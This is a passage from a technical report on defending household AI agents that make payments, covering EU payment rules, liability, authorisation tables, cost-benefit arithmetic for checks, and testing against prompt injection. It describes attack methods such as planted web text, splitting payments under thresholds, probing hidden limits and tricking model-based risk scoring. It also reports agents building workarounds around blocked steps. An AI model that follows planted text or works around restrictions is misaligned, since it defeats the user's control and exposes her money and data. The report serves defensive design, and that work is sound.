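The low-value exemption combines a limit on each payment with a limit on the series, so a thief can't keep making €29 payments indefinitely. The trusted-payee exemption resembles the list of saved payees in earlier examples. It is only as safe as the procedure for changing the list, so the payer has to authenticate herself for every change.

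The exemption for risk analysis depends on the provider's fraud rate. An annex to the regulation sets bands that pair a maximum amount with a reference fraud rate, separately for card payments and credit transfers. To use a band, the provider must keep its own fraud rate for that type of payment at or below the reference rate. The calculation includes payments with and without strong authentication. An auditor, who must sometimes come from outside the company, has to review the method and the reported rates every year.

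Even then, the provider has to check each payment as it happens. It can't use the exemption if it detects abnormal spending, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. An assistant making a legitimate purchase at night from a data centre could trigger several of these warnings. Providers will probably need to learn what normal spending by an agent looks like, and until they do, users can expect extra requests to authenticate.

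The agent's designer could apply the same principle as the bands and let the agent make larger purchases without asking the user only while measured losses on such purchases stay low. If losses rise, the designer could lower the limit again.

### What is unsettled when the user is away

The European rules fit the $90 purchase well. The account holder sees an exact amount and a named shop, and she uses her phone and fingerprint to approve them. The rules fit less well when she signs for a purchase in advance, because she authenticates herself when she signs the open mandates, before the final amount is set. The assistant later signs for that amount with a key that isn't something she knows, something she possesses in the usual sense, or part of her body.

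None of the exemptions solves this in general. A €95 pair of shoes is too expensive for the low-value exemption, and a single purchase at an unknown price isn't a recurring payment. The trusted-payee exemption could work if the shop is already on her list at the bank, and the risk-analysis exemption could work if the provider's record allows that amount. Both apply where "the payer initiates" the payment, and it is unclear from the wording whether she still does so when software acts on a nine-day-old instruction.

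Card payments offer a partial solution. When the payer agrees to have an exact sum blocked on her card, her authentication can apply to that sum. She could agree to a block of €100, and the shop could later charge €95. This is reasonable for a weekend, but during a two-month price watch she would be unable to use the blocked money.

The Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation at the end of October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved it by 45 votes to two. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports a provisional date of 14 December 2026 for Parliament's final vote. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it in the first three months of 2027, as expected, the main rules on fraud refunds would begin between November 2028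 and January 2029.

The regulation will also extend an existing check that compares a payee's name with the account number. This could help with the plumber's bill, where an attacker had substituted his own account. But the check only warns the payer of a mismatch, and if she is away, only the assistant will receive the warning. The payment tool should therefore stop the payment if there is a mismatch, without letting the model decide whether to continue.

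In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail financial services. The review can lead to new rules, but it doesn't itself determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

### Who bears a loss

AP2 doesn't assign losses. It gives the card networks signed evidence and leaves them to set the rules on liability. The new EU regulation will settle some cases, though its refund rules concern fraud in general:

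| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief pays with the account holder's card and she never authorised it | Her payment provider, which must refund her by the end of the next business day unless it has justified grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence |
| A fraudster posing as her payment provider persuades her to pay | Her payment provider, in full, if she promptly tells it and reports the fraud to the police |
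| A romance or investment scam persuades her to pay | The refund right for impersonation doesn't apply, so she may bear the loss herself |
| Her wallet pays $120 although she signed a cap of $99.99 | Unsettled under AP2, though the signed records should show that the wallet failed to enforce the cap |
| Planted text leads the assistant to buy poor shoes within her limits | Unsettled; returning the shoes may be her best remedy |

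A consumer also loses the right to a refund for impersonation if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but her provider has to prove it, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Similar arguments could arise over mandates. A bank might claim that a customer was grossly negligent when she signed a mandate with no payee limit and an $800 cap. She could reply that the assistant drafted it and that the screen showed her only a pair of shoes. A record of exactly what the trusted surface displayed would help to resolve the dispute.

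In the last row of the table, the signed evidence may even count against the user. The mandate shows that she allowed the item, the shop and the price, but AP2 keeps no record of the text that misled her assistant. The assistant's own software should therefore store the pages and tool results that led to each purchase somewhere the agent can't alter them.

Evidence can be incomplete on the seller's side too. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate may name a marketplace as the merchant when a separate seller set the terms and shipped the goods. The card network then has a valid signature from the marketplace but no signed record of the seller responsible. AP2 also does not specify how long each party has to keep its mandates and receipts. If the shoes split after four months, the account holder may need a receipt that only her assistant has kept.

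## Choosing the layers for each kind of request

A designer can choose the layers for each tool call based on how much harm the call can do and how clearly the user authorised it. This avoids running every layer on every action, which would require the account holder's fingerprint even when the household assistant is only opening a recipe.

Authority is clear if the user has named the action, its target and its limit. It is partial if the action serves the user's request but the request leaves open an important detail, such as which account to pay. There is no authority if only the agent or outside text proposed the action. A request also authorizes the steps needed to carry it out.

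### A decision table

Each cell below lists the layers an action needs and the default if one fails. A layer fails when it returns no usable answer, for instance because the checking model is offline. Fixed limits are the permissions, caps and allow rules described earlier. The fast check and full reasoning are the two stages of a model-based check.

| Grade | Clear authority | Partial authority | No authority |
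|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fixed limits, with a fast check for unfamiliar sites. Default: proceed | The same. Default: proceed | Fixed limits and a fast check. Default: stop |
| Moderate | Fixed limits and a fast check, with full reasoning if it objects. Default: ask | The same, after one question about the missing detail. Default: ask | A question before acting. Default: stop |
| High | Fixed limits and both checks every time, with a question if either objects. Default: ask | Fixed limits, both checks and a confirmation that shows the exact details. Default: stop | Block; the agent may suggest the action in its reply. Default: stop |
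| Severe | The agent prepares the action, and the user completes it in a separate process with step-up authentication. Default: stop | The agent collects the missing details and does nothing more until the user has settled them. Default: stop | Block and alert the user. Default: stop |

Two rules apply to the whole table. If the software that enforces the fixed limits fails, the agent stops everything, because nothing else reliably limits the damage. If the default is to ask and the user doesn't reply, the agent stops that action.

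Software can look up most grades, but judging authority usually requires a model. When the model is unsure, the designer should use the column with less authority.

Under the table, the system blocks high-stakes actions that nobody requested, without asking the user to approve them, because people in Yan's experiment often approved such actions when asked. If the agent suggests the action in its reply, the user has to request it herself, which takes more thought than pressing a button.

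A table based only on risk would be simpler, but it would require some unnecessary approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of 89 sources, suggests narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reads, checks by the tool's server for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from the owner for high-risk ones. It counts all payments and external messages as high-risk, so the household assistant would have to ask about every $18 box of dishwasher tablets, even though the account holder had already approved the purchase when she ordered them.

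Software can enforce part of the right-hand column by hiding tools from the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns each tool a fixed risk level and a list of authorisation facts. Tools that send, delete or pay stay hidden until those facts are present.

### Seven requests to the household assistant

| Request | Grade and authority | Layers | If a layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
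| "Compare shoe prices" | Low, clear | A browser that is not logged in, with the payment tool hidden | Proceed |
| "Fill a basket" | Low, clear up to the checkout | Permission to type at one shop, with the payment tool still hidden | Proceed; she can empty the basket |
| "Buy this $90 pair" | Moderate if she can return it, clear | A cap on the total, a named item and shop, a fast check, and her approval on her phone | Ask |
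| "Buy them when the price drops while I'm away" | Moderate, clear within limits she signs | A single-use mandate with the item, shop, maximum and expiry date, and a fast check | Stop, because she isn't there to answer |
| "Pay this $5,000 invoice", which a new payee has emailed | Severe, partial | A phone call to the payee, a check of the name on the account, her fingerprint and an overnight delay | Stop |
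| "Send my medical record to the insurer" | Severe, clear if she names the document and the insurer | A saved address, a document she picks, a preview and her fingerprint | Stop |
| "Sort out my bills" | Mixed, partial | A search and a list, then a separate cell of the table for each bill | Ask, and show her the list |

Filling a basket is harmless only if the assistant can't complete the purchase. Some shops give logged-in customers a one-click purchase button, which works without the assistant's payment tool. The assistant should therefore fill the basket while logged out, or the browser should block the shop's order button.

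The two shoe purchases have the same grade but different defaults. If a check fails while the account holder is present, the assistant asks her one question. If she is away, the assistant has to let the purchase lapse, and she loses only the $25 saving.

The account number comes from an email that anyone could have sent, so even though the invoice looks like a clear order, her authority to pay the firm doesn't yet extend to that account. She should call the firm on a number from an earlier bill or contract, since a forged invoice will contain a forged phone number too. Once the firm confirms the account, she has clear authority to approve the payment the assistant has prepared.

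For the medical record, the designer has to determine whose record it is and how much of it the insurer needs. The account holder can release her own record but not her sister's. A claim for a knee operation may need only one letter, while the full file also describes the depression she had ten years ago. A second model could judge which pages are relevant, but if another company runs that model, the check discloses the record to that company. Here it is better to have the account holder choose the document and have software compare the recipient's address with her saved contacts.

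The request "Sort out my bills" leaves out both facts and permission that the agent needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can search for it or wait for a person to answer. One more search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the burden of asking and waiting that it would save, exceeds the burden of the search. When asking is a small burden, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits, but when the burden is large, it searches longer before asking.

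Searching the mailbox takes little effort, so the assistant should find the amounts and due dates itself. But nothing it finds there gives it permission to pay, even an email that says "please pay today". The assistant could then ask one question: "Electricity ($84) and water ($41) are due to companies you've paid before. Shall I pay both?" If the list also includes the $5,000 invoice, it goes through a separate process.

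### When another check is worth its cost

The table doesn't define where moderate ends and high begins. A simple calculation can help with losses that have a price. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, r the share of wrong actions that a new check would catch, and L the loss from a wrong action, after any refund. The check's benefit is p × r × L per action. The designer should add the check if this benefit exceeds its cost in time, delay and false alarms.

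Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and the user catches half of the wrong ones when asked. Each question takes ten seconds of her time, which is worth $30 an hour, so it costs about 8 cents. Ignoring false alarms, asking is worth the cost when 0.001 × 0.5 × L exceeds 8 cents, where L is the loss from a wrong action. L must therefore be above about $167. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, L must be above about $613.

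The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other checks:

| Check | Assumptions | Pays for losses above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 1 in 1,000 is wrong; she catches 50% | $167 |
| Ask about every action that a model-based check has passed | The check has already stopped 83% of wrong actions; she catches 50% of the rest | $980 |
| Ask only about actions that the model-based check has flagged | About 1 in 6 is wrong; she catches 50% | $1 |
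| Run a model-based check while she waits | 1 in 1,000 is wrong; the check takes 1.57 seconds and catches 80% | $16 |
| Phone the payee | 1 in 1,000 is wrong; the call takes five minutes and catches 90% | $2,800 |

The second and third rows use the error rates of Claude Code's two-stage classifier, which may not carry over to shopping. The order of the layers matters because once a model-based check has removed most of the wrong actions, asking the user about everything it passed is rarely worth their time. But the few actions it flags are wrong so often that asking about them is worthwhile for almost any purchase. The second row's threshold assumes that the user can catch what the model missed, and it is higher if both tend to miss the same cases.

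False alarms raise every threshold. If the user wrongly refuses 1% of good purchases and each wrong refusal costs her $2 in trouble, a question costs about 10 cents instead of 8. The threshold for asking about every action then rises from $167 to about $207.

The best choice also depends on how often the agent is right. In a worked example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot has to diagnose why it dropped an object and choose a repair. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Acting becomes the better choice at 59%. If the cost of a question doubles from three units to six, that threshold drops to 24%, and at ten units the robot should never ask.

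That last result is reasonable for a dropped object but dangerous for a bank transfer. Questions are more disruptive when the user is busy, so under the formula the agent would act without asking her. For actions with severe consequences, the designer should make the agent wait until she can answer.

Checks can also save time when a mistake would only waste work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places confirmations within a long task to minimise its expected total time, including the time to find an error and redo the steps after it. In the paper's experiment, tasks with these confirmations took 13.54% less time than tasks with a single confirmation at the end. The user could usefully take a quick look at the shopping list before the household assistant fills a 60-item basket, even though nothing in the basket is dangerous.

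### Where the calculation goes wrong

The chance of a wrong action, p, is usually a guess, and the threshold for asking is inversely proportional to it. If p is one in 10,000, the threshold rises from $167 to $1,667; if p is one in 100, it falls to $17. The overreach rates that Qu and colleagues measured differed more than a hundredfold between agents, so a figure borrowed from another agent could be far off.

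Averages also hide attacks, because a wrong payment may be very unlikely on most days but almost certain just after the assistant has read a planted message. Software can account for this without estimating any probabilities. For example, Díaz and colleagues describe a rule that stops an agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

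An attacker who learns the threshold will split payments to stay below it. If the assistant asks only about payments above $167, the attacker can take $160 repeatedly.

A running total corrects this. Suppose the software asks the account holder before any payment that takes the week's total for new payees above $167. The thief's first $160 payment goes through, and every later one needs her approval. If she has a 50% chance of refusing each request, and a refusal ends the attack, the thief gets $320 on average. If she refuses only 13.6% of them, he gets about $1,180. The running total therefore also needs a higher hard cap, such as $500 a week, that she can't raise by approving a routine request.

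Some losses, such as a sister's privacy, have no sensible price. Expected losses are also misleading for very large sums. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $60,000 has an expected cost of $60, but the family has only one set of savings and can't average the loss over a thousand households. These cases need bans that no calculation can override. *Authorization Architectures* likewise lets a risk score decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval or logging, but doesn't let it replace a fixed rule such as a ban on sending personal data outside without explicit approval.

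The exact thresholds should also stay out of the agent's prompt, because an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to reveal them. The policy engine can hold the numbers and return only its decision. But a bare decision makes a block harder to explain, and explanations help agents finish their tasks. A reasonable compromise is to return the reason, such as "new payee", without the amount that would have been allowed.

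Keeping the threshold secret does little by itself, because an attacker who controls the agent can find it by trying different amounts. Ten well-chosen attempts are enough to locate a threshold between $0 and $1,000 to within a dollar. The software should limit failed attempts and ask about a few small payments at random. If it asks about one in twenty, a thief who makes ten small payments has a 40% chance of triggering at least one question.

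### Fixed grades and adaptive grades

The grades described so far are fixed, meaning that software applies the same table to everyone. An adaptive grade changes with the circumstances, usually based on a model's assessment or a score. Fixed grades are easier to audit because anyone can read the table and predict the outcome. An adaptive grade can fit the situation better, for example by treating a gift card for the account holder's nephew as routine when a fixed rule for new addresses would stop it.

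*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small model to estimate the probabilities of three choices: executing an action, asking the user and refusing. If refusal isn't the most likely choice, the software divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking, and runs the action if the result reaches a set threshold. The thresholds that best balanced running actions wrongly against asking needlessly were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. A designer can raise the threshold where mistakes would do more harm, without retraining the model.

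Chen and colleagues measured how often each model asked when it should have acted, and how often it acted when it should have asked:

| Model | Asked needlessly | Acted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Safety Sentry, on an email service absent from its training | 16.5% | 7.7% |

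The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used, while the general models had only a prompt. Newer general models may also do better. The last row is the best guide for a designer with different tools. In that row, Safety Sentry triggered an unnecessary question for one in six safe actions.

The model also adapts to a short profile of the user. In pairs of cases where adding a profile changed the right answer, the model scored 88.4% without the profile and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Profiles help users who want to be asked before every deletion, but anyone who can edit a profile can lower a grade. Chen and colleagues included poisoned profiles in the training, but it is safer to store the profile where the agent can't write to it. Changing the threshold never overrides a refusal, but the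 model still missed 7.3% of the actions it should have refused, so ordinary software needs to enforce categorical bans.

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) combines a fixed risk score for each tool with a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. A task gets the score of its riskiest tool. In one example, an agent's task is to change a firewall (risk 9.5 out of 10) and restore a database (7.0). The task scores 9.5, above the threshold of 8.0, so it goes to a human security officer. The model's uncertainty of 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6, would also have sent it there. A task that reads sales leads and posts a count scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.10, so the system approves it without human review.

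The design is right to send the task to a person when either number is too high, because the model's confidence then can't offset the risk of a dangerous tool. But the same model also works out the overall risk from the tools' scores, and planted text could lead it to report a lower figure. Fleming and colleagues leave defences against this to future work and report no experiment. Having software, rather than the model, take the highest score from the list would fix this weakness.

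Shi and colleagues go further by using a ratio of trust to risk that depends on where the information came from. In one example, hidden text in an advert tells an agent to transfer $100. The web text gets a trust value of 0.1, and after the other factors the ratio is 0.027, far below the required 1.5. This correctly blocks the transfer, but the same rule would block it even if the user had ordered it herself. Trust is a product of scores that can't exceed 1, and the transfer has a risk of 1.0, so the ratio can never reach 1.5. The adaptive grade therefore acts as a fixed ban on actions at the top of the risk scale.

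For moderate risks, the ratio does adapt, and an attacker can exploit that. For example, an action might have a risk of 0.5, with a trust of 0.8 in the agent's plan. If the instruction comes from a web page with a trust of 0.1, the ratio is 0.16. If planted text gets the system to treat the page as the user's own words, with a trust of 1, the ratio rises to 1.6 and the action passes a threshold of 1.5. Shi and colleagues recognise the related danger that an attacker could fake low uncertainty.

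The best protection is to let context raise a grade but never lower it below the fixed one. Planted text could then cause extra questions or blocks, but it couldn't remove a check. Only the user should be able to lower the fixed grade, through a settings page the agent can't reach. This is less convenient than the adaptive system, since the account holder has to save her nephew's address before sending him a gift card counts as routine. An attacker could still try to tire her with questions, so the software should pause the task after a few.

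In *FAVA* (2026), a model turns the user's request into structured permissions, and a separate formal check decides whether they cover an action. When something new happens during the task, the software records it and repeats the check before the next action that has an effect. This makes the decision easy to audit, but the model can still misread the request at the start. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) also argues against leaving the whole decision to a model, because such decisions are hard to audit, hard to fit to one user's wishes and unsuitable as the only protection for safety-critical actions.

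### A five-layer design for agents that trade

The decision table starts from the request. Mao and colleagues start from the path of a transaction, and propose five layers for agents that handle money:

| Layer | What it does | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tool hygiene | Cleans outside text, labels messages from other agents and verifies where tools come from | Filtering a shop's product page |
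| Verified execution context | Checks that an action fits the current task, the other party and the permitted sequence | Blocking a payment during a price comparison |
| Payment authorisation and custody | Enforces spending limits and keeps signing keys away from the model | A wallet that enforces the signed cap on the shoes |
| Trust between agents | Authenticates other agents and watches for collusion | Verifying who runs a seller's bargaining agent |
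| Market and compliance monitoring | Adds up exposure, halts trading after warning signs and keeps tamper-evident logs | Halting payments when the week's total is too high |

The two approaches can be combined. Comparing prices needs only the first two layers, while buying the $90 pair also needs payment limits and a running total. The layer for trust between agents isn't needed until the assistant bargains with a seller's agent.

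For a household, the design lacks a layer for the user's confirmation, because Mao and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that trade without approval for each transaction. It also does little to protect the medical record, which involves no payment. They derived the layers from published work and did not test them together, so the design is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how much risk remains. They compared eight payment protocols and tool interfaces and found that none covered all five of their categories of threat.

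They similarly conclude that adjusting a policy to circumstances may reconcile some autonomy with control, but that the agent still needs hard limits on the money it can access.

### Weighing security, usefulness, delay, privacy and upkeep

*Authorization Architectures* explains that the closer a check is to the money or data, rather than to the model, the more power it has to enforce a decision and the less information it has about the task. The account holder's bank can enforce a weekly cap even if an attacker controls the assistant, but it can't tell whether she asked for running shoes. A designer who can build only one check on payments should put it at the bank or wallet and accept that some bad purchases under the cap will go through.

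Strict limits also block some legitimate work, as AgentCap's did. A household might accept that for payments to strangers but resent it for recipe searches, which is a reason to apply the strictest rules only in the lower rows of the decision table.

Delay adds up in the same way. Chen and colleagues' model takes 1.57 seconds to review a step, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needs. Reviewing every step of a 30-step task would add about 47 seconds, but only about 8 if 25 low-risk steps skip the check. A household can also wait longer than a trading firm, because a purchase such as a pair of shoes rarely loses value in ten minutes.

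Privacy can conflict with security, because most checks need data. A running total of spending requires a record of what the family buys, and a log that could settle a dispute may contain letters from the doctor. Chen and colleagues' model is small enough to run on one graphics processor, so a company could keep its checks in-house. Few households could do that, so when building for households, the designer should send the checking model only what it needs, such as the fact that an address is new, and set a date for deleting the logs.

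The table has only twelve cells, but its upkeep is easy to underestimate because the grades go out of date when tools change. An assistant that could only read a calendar becomes much more dangerous when an update lets it send invitations, even if nobody has changed its instructions. Fleming and colleagues recommend linking risk scores to a company's inventory of its systems, so that the scores change when the systems do. A household has no such inventory, so its software should treat any new or changed tool as severe until someone has graded it.

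## Testing the combined defence and watching it in use

After choosing the layers for each request, a designer still needs to know how many harmful actions get past all of them together. The designer can't calculate this from the layers' separate miss rates, because those rates don't show which actions more than one layer misses.

### When miss rates multiply

If two checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Suppose a fixed rule and a model-based check each miss one harmful action in ten. With independent failures, one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same actions, the second check adds no protection and one in ten still gets through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of layers, and notes that the result needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

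The experiment in which 1,053 testers answered permission prompts shows some overlap between people and a classifier. Anthropic published enough counts to sort the dangerous commands by who stopped them:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers caught only six of those, so 110 would have got past both. The testers approved 86.4% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, as multiplying the two miss rates assumes, they would have approved about 100 of the 116 and caught 16, more than twice as many as they did. Adding the testers lowered the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%.

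Each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, so these counts measure inattentive review. They don't show how many of the classifier's misses the account holder would catch if software prompted her about two unusual payments a month.

Layers that work in different ways seem less likely to miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected the verdicts of one set of fixed rules and four model judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a defence should block. The rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. By the same calculation, 1.1% should have got past two judges that each missed 10.5%, but 5.2% did.

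Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(J) / ln(g)

J is the share of harmful actions that get past every layer, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, J is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3. The second judge added roughly a third of the protection that an independent layer would have. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, so together they protected about as well as two independent layers. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

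For the household assistant, this favours pairing a payment cap with one model-based check over adding a second model-based check. But Yang found no detectable link between the rules and the judges, which doesn't prove they are independent, and the study didn't test attacks adapted to the checks. The rules also have to cover the right actions. They missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing and software-delivery actions they weren't written for.

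A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the combined defence. When Yang added a pack of rules to the rule layer, that layer's misses fell by about a fifth. But every dangerous action that had got past three judges and the original rules still got through after the new rules were added.

The measured miss rate also depends on how the tester counts questions to the user. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% when Yang counted passing an action to a human reviewer as a catch, and 9.8% when Yang did not. In Yan's household experiment, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model passed to them. A question should therefore count as a catch only if the person refuses the action.

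### What zero successful attacks proves

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their public versions of 17 July 2026. The company prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic reports these attack success rates:

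| Agent | Permission checks off | Automated review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average for its latest models | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zeros are very little evidence about auto mode itself. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is clearer evidence that a layer works, even though the combined result was worse.

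Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it did not include in the comparison. Evidence from a large contest suggests that this did not put Claude at a disadvantage. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that had worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If Opus 4.7 is easier to deceive than its successors, attacks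 optimised against it would tend to fail against them.

Even for attacks like these, zero successes does not rule out a real risk. If all 720 runs against one model were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. But ten runs of the same scenario may well turn out the same way, and if only the 72 scenarios were independent, that rate rises to about 4%. A malicious comment on a popular recipe page could reach 10,000 household assistants, and even at a 0.4% success rate it would take control of about 40 of them.

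Attackers can also try more than once. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a separate benchmark in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of deceiving Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15, a tenfold increase. The chance would have reached about 3% if the attempts had been independent, so their outcomes were somewhat correlated.

A fixed set of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because developers can fix the weaknesses the set reveals but the attacks never change in response. Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed more often. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the success rate against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with one developed for that model. The model is long out of date, so the size of the gap is only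 of historical interest. But in late August 2026, only weeks after Anthropic published its 0% results, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for a new attack on auto mode.

### A test plan

A designer should run the same test cases with no outside checks, with each layer alone, with every layer except one, and with all of them. The run without checks shows what the agent attempts. Leaving out one layer at a time shows what each adds to the others. The configuration matters because results can depend on it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but this held only with auto mode on.

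Some agents attempt harmful actions too rarely for such a test to work. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Code proposed no unauthorised action in any of 288 runs, even without the guard under study, so the runs couldn't measure the guard's effect. The designer can instead give the harmful tool call directly to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

Each harmful case needs a harmless twin, because a defence that blocks everything also stops every attack. The household assistant's tests might include these pairs:

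| Request | Grade and authority | Harmful case | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compare shoe prices" | Low, clear | A page's hidden text leads the assistant to open an address containing her phone number | It opens another shop's public page |
| "Order the usual tablets" | Moderate, clear | The basket contains 40 boxes | The basket contains one box |
| "Send my nephew a gift card" | High, partial | The address comes from an unknown sender's email | The address is in her contacts, and she confirms it |
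| "Send my medical record to the insurer" | Severe, clear | The recipient differs from the saved address by one letter | The saved address, with her fingerprint |

Results should be reported separately for each grade and kind of request. CAISI tested five attacks on an agent and found an average success rate of 57%, which hid large differences between them. One attack only sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another stole and deleted the user's largest files. If these two swapped success rates, the average would stay the same but the danger would be much greater.

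To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, a tester needs about 300 independent cases with no misses, or about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 0.1%. A fixed spending limit can be tested with far fewer cases, such as payments just below, at and just above the limit, plus several payments started at the same moment. This is another reason to protect savings with a fixed rule.

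Tests need similar numbers of harmless cases. *CodeIPI*, an open test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute, mixes 35 cases of planted instructions with 10 harmless ones and reports no false alarms. Including harmless cases is good practice, but a check that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless cases would still raise no false alarms in a set of ten about one time in 18.

### What restrictions do to ordinary work

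A defence can also fail by making an agent too slow or expensive to use. The benchmark *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured this for 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times under three levels of restriction. At the open level, it had full control of its isolated computer. The middle level took away administrator rights. The strictest level also limited it to approved internet sites and let it write to only a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them in advance.

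Every agent completed fewer tasks at the strictest level than at the open one, and every agent cost more to run:

| Agent | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

A designer who looked only at completed tasks would prefer Grok 4.5, although its cost more than doubled. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest rules because they required forbidden actions. Excluding those seven, task completion fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. Small differences between agents mean little with three attempts per task.

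The agents rarely gave up when the system blocked them. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that produced wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, almost all of the extra cost came from agents building a way around the blocked step, for instance by assembling a tool from its source code. Such workarounds can be legitimate, but they mean that a designer can't expect a blocked agent to stop by itself.

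A simple check predicted most of the losses. Before testing any agent, Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's known solution for each task under the strictest rules. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where the known solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% where it needed changes. The household assistant's designer could do the same check by carrying out each common request by hand with the assistant's own permissions. If the school's form won't upload from that account, the assistant will struggle too.

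*Permission Denied* measures how much restrictions interfere with ordinary tasks, but doesn't test whether they stop attacks. The designer needs both results for the same configuration, because a rule that prevents one theft in a thousand attempts may not be worth losing a sixth of ordinary tasks.

### Testing again after every change

Replacing the model that runs a check can change the results, even if the instructions stay the same. In one of Yang's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 but raised four false alarms. An earlier set of verdicts, recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and six false alarms, but it was collected with different instructions and larger batches. The designer therefore has to test the model and its instructions together.

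The model can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one judge, but Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field naming the model that served the call. Software should record that field for every call and alert the designer when it changes.

Google continuously tests Chrome's agent with an automated system that, according to Parker, builds hostile websites in an isolated environment. The system starts with attacks that security researchers wrote and uses language models to produce more. It prioritises attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as unauthorised payments or stolen credentials, and those delivered through content that reaches many people, such as adverts and social media posts. Engineers can see how each change to the agent affects the attack success rate, which helps them catch old weaknesses that return.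 Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the combined layers perform.

### What a log should record

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Once the agent is in use, a log can reveal the others. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, and each shows a different fact that a log needs:

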